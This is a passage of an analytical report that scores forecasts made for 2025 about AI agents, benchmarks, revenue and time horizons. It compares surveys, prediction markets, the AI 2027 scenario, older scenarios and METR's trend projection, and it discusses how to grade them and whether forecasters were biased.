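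Cotra forecast revenue of about $17 billion, and at first blamed the miss on misreading the question as asking for total 2025 revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. But Cotra then realised that the forecast must have come from multiplying the supplied starting value by a growth factor, so the misreading made no difference. This is direct evidence that at least one skilled respondent used the low starting value without correcting it. The forecast implied 3.6-fold growth. Applied to a starting value of $6.4 billion, that gives about $23 billion, which reduces Cotra's miss from a factor of 1.8 to 1.3.

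A forecaster can therefore finish third and still make large errors, because a leaderboard only compares people with one another. The same caution applies to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which reports that three of the organisation's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, all in the top tenth. They did especially well on the questions about Cybench and public concern. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. In each case they had expected too much progress.

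The AI Futures Project lists only staff who agreed to show their names, so the ranks may not represent everyone there. Its researcher Eli Lifland kept his own entry anonymous because he also chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. That seems sensible, but an outside grader would have been better.

The survey gives little support for the idea that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a naive reading, because the forecasts were about right on benchmarks. But people who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found that a gap this small could easily be chance. If the two groups forecast 2025 equally well, we can't use the results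 to judge which is right about the 2030s.

### Metaculus and Manifold

AI Digest's questions also appeared on prediction platforms, where very few people took part. The table compares the survey with Metaculus in early 2025 and with Manifold in February 2025, with the number of people in parentheses. For Manifold, the percentage is the probability that traders gave to the range that later contained the outcome.

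| Question | Survey median | Metaculus median | Manifold, probability of the right range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 (380) | 1.25 (12) | 20% (6) | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% (378) | 89.3% (12) | 24% (15) | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% (345) | 70.3% (8) | 20% (7) | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% (352) | 70.8% (10) | 21% (9) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% (353) | 65.7% (15) | 12% (14) | 40.7% |
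| Revenue | $16 billion (317) | $16.3 billion (8) | No market | $30.4 billion |

The Metaculus forecasters expected higher scores than the survey's respondents on all five benchmarks. Their forecasts were more accurate than the survey's on Cybench and OSWorld, about as accurate on SWE-bench Verified, and less accurate on RE-Bench and especially FrontierMath. Unlike many of the survey's respondents, they answered after o3's results came out, which gave them an advantage. Their error on revenue was almost the same as the survey's.

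With so few people, a handful of newcomers can change the forecast. The Metaculus median for the SWE-bench Verified question was 79.8% when five people had answered, about a point below the outcome, and 89.3% when twelve had. Ten forecasters in a group run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team did worse in February 2025, with a Metaculus median of 94.2% and a middle half from 90.5% to 96.9%. The early median was probably close by luck, and there are too few forecasters to tell whether anyone on the platform understood the benchmark better than the survey's respondents.

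Metaculus publishes the spread of its forecasts, which makes the revenue miss look milder. In March 2025 its nine forecasters had a median of $17.5 billion and a middle 50% range of $11.1 billion to $28.3 billion. The outcome was a little above that range, as a quarter of outcomes should be if the forecasts are well calibrated. Later in the year, when thirteen people had answered, the estimate rose to $29.9 billion. That was very accurate, but most of the growth had already happened, so it shouldn't count as a forecast for the year.

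The February figures for Manifold come from markets in which people could win cash prizes. The site was closing down this kind of betting and settled the markets at their current prices, so their resolutions don't show what happened, but the prices are still dated forecasts. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* had 15 traders. Its FrontierMath market had 14, OSWorld nine, Cybench seven and RE-Bench six.

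Across the five markets, those prices have an average log score of 2.4 bits. Spreading the probability evenly over the available ranges would have scored 2.6 bits. That baseline is somewhat arbitrary because the ranges were of unequal width, but the traders evidently added very little information.

The play-money versions of the same questions drew more people but did not always produce better forecasts. Later in 2025, the 113 traders in Manifold's FrontierMath market gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and 9% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the outcome fell. In February the cash-prize traders had erred in the other direction, giving 59% to scores above 50%. Manifold's traders did better on SWE-bench Verified, where 51 of them gave 59% to the correct range at about the same time as the FrontierMath forecast.

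In the OSWorld market, traders also had to guess which version of the benchmark the organisers would accept. The price in such a market combines a forecast about agents with a forecast about that ruling. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025*, Lifland said that the question should resolve on the original version as best he could estimate it, and a trader later decided that the revised version counted after all. The market had 34 traders and resolved to the range from 70% to 80%.

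Other resolved questions had just as few participants. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, which Anthropic won, had eleven traders. On Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), fifteen forecasters at one point expected the date to be 7 January 2026. A week before that date, the best score was still nine points below 90%.

None of these questions covered how many people would use agents or whether agents would do a particular job at work. Revenue is the closest proxy for adoption, but it includes revenue from chatbots. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, and this weakness clearly applies to agents outside programming.

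### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has a longer horizon and a much better mix of participants. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

None of the AI questions concerned agents directly, but four tested whether participants had foreseen how fast language models would improve. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and MMLU (a knowledge test). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

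| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on every question, with an average log score of 3.7 bits against 2.2. The four results aren't independent, though, because they all depend on how fast language models improved.

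The experts' advantage on AI may also come partly from a general tendency among experts to expect progress. On climate technology, where progress was slower than either group forecast, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These were different experts from those who answered the AI questions, but in both fields the specialists expected more from the technology than the generalists did.

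Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did worse than both predicting no change and extrapolating the past trend, but taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat predicting no change, and none that it beat the trend. A median from several hundred people, as in AI Digest's survey, is therefore harder to beat than most of the individual forecasts in it, which makes it a demanding benchmark for a chief executive's forecast.

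In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy also had no meaningful correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity. That fits the AI Digest result on timelines and is another reason not to treat a good record on 2025 as evidence that a forecaster will be right about 2035.

### Earlier benchmark contests

Forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021 with professional superforecasters. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model reached about 50% that month.

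Steinhardt then made forecasts for 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. These forecasts were good, since both results were fairly close to the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* groups them with the earlier underestimate, although it was other forecasters who again expected too little. Two results are too few to establish calibration, but they suggest that a forecaster can correct for a very large miss within a couple of years. By the end of 2024, AI Digest's respondents had several such misses to learn from, and their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were correspondingly closer.

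## Scoring published scenarios and trend projections

Graders can score survey questions one at a time because each has its own deadline and answer. The events in a scenario depend on each other, so an early delay usually pushes back everything after it. If every event happened three months late, a grader who checked each one on its stated date could give the scenario no hits, the same score as a scenario whose events never happened.

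Detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland said that the team tried to make the scenario as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He thought they had put the chance of the particular goals its AIs adopt at maybe 10% or 20%. Ten independent details that each had a 70% chance would all come true less than 3% of the time. Leaving out every unlikely event would also be a mistake. A dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month is unlikely in any given month, but it has about a two in three chance of happening at least once over three years.

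The scenario's dates are not quite forecasts either. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. The scenario has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, while Lifland's median was 2030. A superhuman coder is an AI that does any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. A Brier or log score would need probabilities that the authors never attached to the story, so it makes more sense to compare the pace of real progress with the scenario's.

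### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier compares how long reality and the scenario took to get from the same starting point to the same value:

pace multiplier = (scenario's date − start date) / (actual date − start date)

A score of 1 means reality was on schedule, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. If reality hasn't reached the scenario's value yet, the grader finds when the scenario passed reality's current value and uses that as the scenario's date.

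For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The table counts from the first day of each month.

| Start date | Scenario's time to $500 billion | Actual time | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5 months | 9 months | 0.56 |
| March 2025 | 3 months | 7 months | 0.43 |
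| April 2025 | 2 months | 6 months | 0.33 |

OpenAI was four months late in every row, but an earlier start makes that delay a smaller share of the total time. The fairest start is the publication date, because the forecasters already knew about earlier events. The AI Futures Project's figure was 44%, according to a comment by Lifland on the newsletter Second Thoughts. A March start gives almost the same figure, and so does an April start if "June" means the middle of the month (0.42).

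Valuations are also hard to score because they change only when a company raises money or sells shares, so the result depends heavily on the month someone checks. OpenAI's official valuation was $500 billion on 31 December, and a grader comparing that figure with the scenario would get 2/9, or 0.22. By spring 2026, Lifland wrote, valuations were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario had for April.

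The AI Futures Project also uses the pace multiplier to revise its forecasts, dividing the remaining time in the scenario by it. The scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, this becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but the group expects slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

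### How the numbers in *AI 2027* held up

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario against what had happened by the end of 2025. Its averages ranged from 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which it summarised as roughly 65%. The table gives the main results, with the revenue and SWE-bench multipliers calculated from the group's published figures.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace multiplier |
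|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| 80% time horizon | Curve from the April 2025 model | Slightly ahead | 1.04 |
| Speedup of AI research from AI | 1.5-fold by early 2026 | Lower, and hard to measure | 0.17 |
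| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule | Near 1 |

#### Revenue

Lifland wrote that revenue and valuation together averaged 80% of the scenario's pace, so if valuation was at 44%, revenue must have been at about 116%. *AI 2027* projected in a footnote that AI companies' revenue would triple during 2025, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, though by much less than the respondents to AI Digest's survey did.

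The leading company in the scenario, OpenBrain, is fictional, so a grader has to decide which real company to compare with it. The AI Futures Project used OpenAI for revenue and valuation and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for SWE-bench Verified. Choosing whichever company leads on each measure is generous to the scenario, in which a single company is ahead on almost everything.

#### SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld

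The scenario forecast a 13-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025. The best score that the AI Futures Project accepted was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. If the scenario's score rose in a straight line, it would have reached 74.5% after 19% of the forecast period.

That multiplier is probably too low, because the starting and final scores seem to have been measured under different rules. The starting score of 72% looks like OpenAI's 71.7% for o3, which counted the best of several attempts. The final score of 74.5% allowed one attempt per problem. One reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) mentions that Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 80.2% when it could make many attempts in parallel. Using that as the final score gives a multiplier of 8.2/13, or 0.63. If only single attempts count, the starting score was about 65%, and the multiplier is 9.5/20, or 0.48. The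 forecast was too high by any of these measures, but perhaps by half as much as the table suggests.

Extrapolating a simple trend would have led to nearly the same error. Another reply pointed out that the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models had risen from 33.4% in June 2024 to 72.7% in May 2025, or about 3.5 points a month. Extending that trend gave 83% for the end of August, two points below the scenario.

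"Mid-2025" could also mean several dates. One of the scenario's authors said in the same discussion that numbers in the text refer to the end of each period, so "mid-2025" means the end of August. By the same rule, "early 2026" means the end of April.

The scenario predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer jobs, by mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026. A straight line between those points gives 72.6% on 31 December 2025. Epoch AI's revised result for that date is also 72.6%, so agents were on schedule. But with the 66.3% that Epoch AI first reported, the pace multiplier is 0.63, because the line reached that score in September. Both figures are doubtful because the benchmark's tasks have changed. Still, the scenario did better here than the survey's median forecast of 60%.

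The scenario's footnotes also include early-2026 targets of 1.3 on RE-Bench and 85% on Cybench. A pace multiplier can be calculated before a target is due, and by 31 December 2025 the best scores were 1.13 and 82%. If the best scores from January 2025 still stood in April, the multipliers are about 1.1 for RE-Bench and about 1.3 for Cybench. Agents were therefore ahead of the scenario on machine-learning engineering and hacking tasks, but behind it on fixing bugs.

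#### Time horizons and the mistaken graph

The time-horizon forecast has two multipliers because *AI 2027* came with two curves. Its model simulated many possible paths to a superhuman coder, but the graph shown to readers didn't come from that model. Lifland later explained that he ran out of time to use a path from the model, so he drew a simpler curve that reached a superhuman coder at roughly the right date.

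In the simpler curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, any number of doublings fits within 4.5/0.15 = 30 months. A critic who writes as titotal showed that the curve on the graph was barely within the range of the model's own paths. It also had longer time horizons in 2025 than a typical path. Actual progress was 0.66 times the pace on the graph and 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model.

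The published graph is the stricter standard because it is what readers saw in April 2025, while the model's path is more lenient. The AI Futures Project reported both comparisons but described time horizons as on pace. It added that the multiplier would have fallen between the two if it had used its newer model in April 2025.

The graph was a separate mistake from the errors in the model's code and assumptions. AI Futures Project agreed in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) that fixing one bug titotal found would have delayed its median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including some from Peter Johnson, another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 on the version of the model that extends time horizons. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to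 about 30%.

The AI Futures Project and titotal still disagree about whether time horizons should grow ever faster. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI which outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards if AI can reach that point. Someone who thinks a time horizon measures how hard tasks are, rather than how long they take people, has less reason to accept this, since there will always be harder tasks. The AI Futures Project accepts titotal's more practical objection that many different curves fit the existing data. The results for 2025 don't settle the matter, because a gently bending curve looks almost the same as a steady one over a few months.

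#### Uplift and computing power

In the scenario, uplift means how much faster a company's algorithms improve with AI's help. An uplift of 1.5 means a week with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The measure includes time spent waiting for experiments to run, so uplift is normally much smaller than the speedup in writing code. The pace multiplier for uplift was only 17%, which Second Thoughts at first took to mean that uplift was 17% of the predicted level.

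Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that the slope was about as expected but the whole line was lower. He and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, and they overestimated how much AI was already helping. By the end of 2025, their estimate of uplift had risen to about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

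Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and it really rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Uplift grew as fast as predicted, but the pace multiplier is zero because uplift only reached the scenario's starting value at the end of the year. The low multiplier therefore mostly reflects a mistake about early 2025. That mistake still matters because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. All of these uplift figures are the authors' guesses, because nobody can measure uplift directly.

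Computing power was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Once its new data centres are running, the scenario's leading company can train a model with 10^28 operations. This is described as a thousand times as much as GPT-4, but it is 500 times the scenario's own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. But companies don't publish these figures, so the group couldn't rule out a larger one.

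### Why the average is 65% or 75%

The 65% figure averages over categories. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen are about computing power, where the scenario did well. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged 53%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't count for nearly half of the result. This seems right, since computing power matters in the scenario mainly for what it lets AI do.

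Averaging by category still leaves room for judgement. Treating revenue and valuation as one category, weighting it equally with the other four topics in the table, and setting computing power at 1 gives an average of 0.64. This is a rough reconstruction, but it falls within the published range. Using 0.66 instead of 1.04 for time horizons would alone lower the average to 0.56, while leaving out SWE-bench Verified would alone raise it to 0.75.

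In August 2026 the group published a second grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old, so the rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that progress caught up with the scenario. Some of the increase came from revenue, which had kept growing faster than predicted. The biggest miss was a forecast of how many people would consider AI an important public issue, the same kind of question on which AI Digest's respondents had guessed too high.

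A pace of 65% is slower than the scenario but faster than some of its authors expected. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Arrival in the middle of 2030, Lifland's median year, would take 63 months, an average pace of 37%. The comparison is loose, because Lifland may have expected progress to start quickly and then slow down. But a grader who calls 65% a failure of the authors' forecasting is scoring the scenario rather than their beliefs.

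### What *AI 2027* predicted about agents

The AI Futures Project judged that most of the scenario's descriptive claims were on pace. The table shows new grades for the claims about agents and the companies that build them, with no credit for what was already true in April 2025.

| Claim for 2025 | Authors' verdict | Verdict under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants that check before buying | Correct | Already largely true of Operator |
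| These agents struggle to gain widespread use | Correct | True |
| Coding agents work more like employees and take instructions through Slack or Teams | Right in spirit, but little use of Slack or Teams | Partial |
| Research agents search the web for half an hour | Fairly accurate | Already true of OpenAI's Deep Research |
| Agents are often unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month | Broadly accurate | Already true |
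| The leading company's newest model is great at helping with AI research | Helped with coding, less with other research | Partial |
| Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Wrong: at most two months | False |

Only four of the seven claims predicted a change or an outcome that was still uncertain. One of these was true, two were partly true and one was false. The hit rate is 25% if partly true claims get no credit and 50% if they get half credit, which is much less impressive than the summary suggests.

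The stricter rule gives the claim about unreliability slightly too little credit. Agents could have become dependable by August 2025, and some company leaders expected them to, so predicting that they wouldn't took some judgement, even though assuming no change would have led to the same prediction.

The grading also left out a miss. In the scenario, the leading company uses its best model internally for months before the public gets anything comparable. A reader pointed out that by early 2026 customers seemed to be getting the best coding agents about a month after the companies' own staff. One author agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

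### Checks by outsiders

Outside graders were not consistently harsher on AI 2027 than its own authors were. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, written in mid-July 2025, checked only the scenario's two numerical benchmark forecasts, and found best scores of 45.2% on OSWorld and about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. It estimated that reaching the targets might take six months instead of three, and that slowing the whole scenario by the same factor would put self-improving AI in 2029. It also criticised an early tracker for giving the scenario "100% accuracy" by counting claims that were obvious or already true.

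*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the August predictions had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on a revised version of OSWorld, and in early October an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 82%, close to the target of 85%.

Commenters disputed both results. The scenario had forecast scores on the original OSWorld, where one commenter estimated that the best system was still at about 56%. The 82% score on SWE-bench Verified relied on many parallel attempts. Even a one-month delay on a forecast made about five months ahead is a slowdown of around a fifth.

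A more basic objection was that forecasts made only a few months ahead prove little. One commenter thought that even a hardcore sceptic of the scenario would have been unlikely to miss these targets by much more. Another said that their own expectations differed from the scenario's only from the start of 2027, when its AIs begin to do AI research with little human help. Results from 2025 can't show which of two people is right if they disagree only about 2027. The 2025 scores are therefore evidence of the authors' skill at extending trends, but they hardly test the claim that made the scenario famous.

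Lifland disagrees with the strongest form of this argument. He expects evidence about the larger dispute to appear before AI can replace researchers, although it will need careful interpretation. The most obvious evidence to look for is uplift, because the scenario depends on it growing quickly, but nobody can measure it well.

Another independent tracker, maintained by someone who works on corporate AI adoption, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Its maintainer reports that 27, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 without a clear verdict raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%.

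Neither percentage is a hit rate, because "on track" usually describes a prediction that isn't due yet. The tracker's maintainer also compares its verdicts with the AI Futures Project's grading, so the two sources aren't fully independent. The tracker's most useful finding is that predicted capabilities tended to arrive late, while some predicted risks arrived early. For example, the scenario put strong autonomous hacking in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

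The authors' own estimate falls within the range of outside estimates. The July check implied a pace of about 0.5 and the October check about 0.8. Self-grading seems to have affected the numbers less than the descriptive claims, whose wording leaves more room for generous grading.

### Two older scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024 and made few claims about agents that were due by the end of 2025. The closest is its forecast that AI would outpace many college graduates by "2025/26". That date is a range, like Amodei's "three to six months", so the forecast can't be scored as wrong until December 2026. Two other forecasts, that chatbots would turn into something like a co-worker and that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, are dated 2027.

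On 31 December 2025 the evidence on the graduates claim was mixed. AI systems answered exam questions and wrote reports better than most graduates do, but the best agents completed only about 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In 2026 GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of short professional tasks. The claim would already count as true if graded on exams, but false if graded on whole jobs. A grader should therefore mark it as not yet due and decide before the deadline which reading to use.

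Aschenbrenner's essay was more accurate about the inputs to AI training. He expected computing power and better algorithms each to make training about three times as effective every year, and growth was close to that. His forecast for AI revenue has a deadline in mid-2026, and its accuracy will depend on whose revenue is counted.

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Its chapter for 2025 is a much harder test than *AI 2027* because it looks more than four years ahead. Scores for its main claims about agents follow.

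| Claim for 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Roughly true, about three years early |
| Developers build large pretrained models into bigger systems and train them by trial and error to act as agents | True |
| Progress comes from letting models work longer before they answer, not from making them bigger | Mostly true |
| A million players join a website to play Diplomacy against AI | False |

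Meta's Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online Diplomacy league in November 2022. Kokotajlo had expected this kind of success to take about 47 months, and it took 15, so the pace multiplier is about 3. Whether the top tenth counts as expert play is debatable. The second and third claims are more important because they describe quite well how companies produced the reasoning models and coding agents of 2025. Kokotajlo placed the age of the AI assistant in 2026, so that claim wasn't yet due at the end of 2025.

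*AI 2027* calls the 2021 scenario "surprisingly successful" but says it got many things wrong. It lists correct predictions of models that reason step by step, training runs that cost $100 million and restrictions on chip exports. Kokotajlo overestimated how effective AI would make propaganda. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

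The 2021 scenario may have done well by luck. People talk about it partly because it did well, and nobody has collected the other stories written that year about AI in 2025, a few of which could have been right by chance even if most were wrong. But its claim about training models to act as agents was specific and unusual for 2021, so the result is still some evidence of skill.

### METR's seven-month doubling

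METR's projection is easier to score than any scenario, because it consists of one number that grows at one rate. Kwa and colleagues didn't publish a forecast for December 2025, but the doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, that they reported in March implies one. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February and had a time horizon of about an hour. By 31 December, 310 days later, the trend gives

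60 minutes · 2^(310/207) ≈ 169 minutes

or about 2.8 hours.

The actual time horizon was longer. METR (2026) estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The table shows the base-2 log error of the trend and two other simple rules against this estimate.

| Rule for 31 December 2025 | Time horizon | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| No change since February | 1 hour | −2.3 |
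| Doubling every seven months | 2.8 hours | −0.8 |
| Doubling every four months | 5.8 hours | +0.3 |

The seven-month doubling trend was much more accurate than a forecast of no change, with a skill score of 0.66, but its projection was too low by a factor of 1.7. Time horizons doubled about 2.3 times, while the trend predicted 1.5 doublings, for a pace multiplier of 1.5. At seven months per doubling, models would not have reached Opus 4.5's level until June 2026.

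Kwa and colleagues also noticed that time horizons had grown faster since 2024, doubling about every four months. A forecast based on those recent models would have been slightly too high but much closer to the outcome than one based on the longer trend. In March 2025, though, it was unclear which trend to use, because the longer one rested on six years of data and the faster one on only a few models, which might have been a temporary run of good results. *AI 2027* allowed for the faster growth, which is partly why the scenario did well on time horizons.

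METR's measurement of Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend's 2.8 hours is inside that interval, so this result alone can't show that the projection was wrong. GPT-5 also scored above the trend, which is some evidence that the projection was too low. METR measured it at 138 minutes on the same set of tasks, while the seven-month trend gave about 104 minutes for its August release. But both results come from METR's tasks, so they aren't independent.

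The projection should be scored on the original task suite, because Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend to it. On the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026, the trend is faster and the projection looks worse. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because of the new suite and partly because newer models had stayed on the fast trend.

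The same researchers' longer-term projection, that AI would complete month-long software tasks by around 2030, is still open. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly five doublings beyond the task length Opus 4.5 can handle. Even at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2028.

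## Testing for bias by source, horizon and type of claim

A forecaster who is often wrong is biased only if the errors tend to run in one direction. Someone who knows about a bias can correct for it in the next forecast before its deadline. Forecasts for 2025 seem to show such biases, but the evidence for each is a few outcomes, and the forecasts behind it usually differ in several ways at once. Company leaders expected agents to take over work too early, superforecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, and forecasts from 2022 look lower than those from late 2024.

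### The scored forecasts in one table

The table sorts the scored forecasts by who made them, how far in advance they were made and what they were about. "Too low" means AI did better, earned more or worried more people than the forecaster expected.

| Who and when | Horizon | What AI can do | Revenue | Use and jobs | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Up to 3 years | Too low on all four questions | None | None | None |
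| AI experts, 2022 | Up to 3 years | Too low on all four, by less | None | None | None |
| AI Digest's respondents, December 2024 to January 2025 | About 1 year | Two close, two too low, one too high | Too low | None | Too high |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | 10 to 11 months | One close, one too low, three too high | Too low | None | None |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Mostly 4 to 9 months | Mixed | Slightly too low | About right | Too high |
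| Company leaders, April 2024 to March 2025 | 6 to 20 months | Too high | About right | Mostly too high | None |
| Marcus, New Year 2025 | 1 year | Right | None | Right | None |

Twelve of the 28 combinations are empty, and only *AI 2027* has an entry under every heading. AI Digest didn't ask how many people would use agents, and company leaders rarely forecast benchmark scores. Comparing the row averages would therefore mean comparing executives' forecasts about jobs with a crowd's forecasts about test scores, and a reader could easily blame the source for an error that comes from the subject.

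With enough resolved questions, a grader can test for bias. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, did this for 69 questions about AI that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned. For each question, Prieto recorded the percentile at which the outcome fell in the crowd's forecast. These percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the crowd is unbiased, and bunch near the top if it keeps expecting too little progress.

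The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers on various topics. These errors cancelled out, so the 69 percentiles were evenly spread and the crowd seemed unbiased. The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was too large to be due to chance. Prieto was less sure what it meant, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI progress. One concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

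Nobody has 69 resolved questions about agents in 2025, but a grader with fewer can compare forecasts that share a question and a similar date.

### Matched pairs

AI Digest's median respondent expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of December 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% at the end of August. The best scores on those dates were 80.9% and 74.5%. Because the deadlines differ, the share of issues left unsolved is a fairer comparison. That share was 1.6 times what the median respondent expected and 1.7 times what *AI 2027* predicted, so both forecasts were too optimistic by nearly the same factor.

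The scenario and the survey weren't independent, though. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, also answered the survey, and some respondents started from the same misleading score of about 72%. Their agreement is good evidence that people who follow AI closely were too optimistic about this benchmark, but it does little to show that two separate methods failed.

The scenario's revenue forecast looks much more accurate than the survey's. *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for its leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey's median forecast for three companies was $16 billion, about half the outcome. But these forecasts cover different quantities. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.6-fold during 2025, while the combined revenue of Anthropic and xAI grew more than tenfold.

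The scenario's footnote on AI companies' revenue can be compared more closely with the survey. It projected that revenue would triple in 2025, which would have taken the three companies from $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion, a log error of −0.66. The survey's error was −0.93 on the question as worded, or −0.48 if respondents thought the outdated starting value was current. Both underestimated revenue growth, and the scenario was graded well mainly because its graders compared it with the slower-growing company.

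The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows the cleanest comparison between sources, because superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions in the same months. On the four AI questions, the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes, on average, as the superforecasters did.

For company leaders, the only matched pair is Amodei's forecast about code and the reply by IBM's Krishna, who was closer at the deadline. "Company leaders" is a loose category, since both men run technology companies but Amodei's sells the model that writes the code.

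### Company leaders and superforecasters

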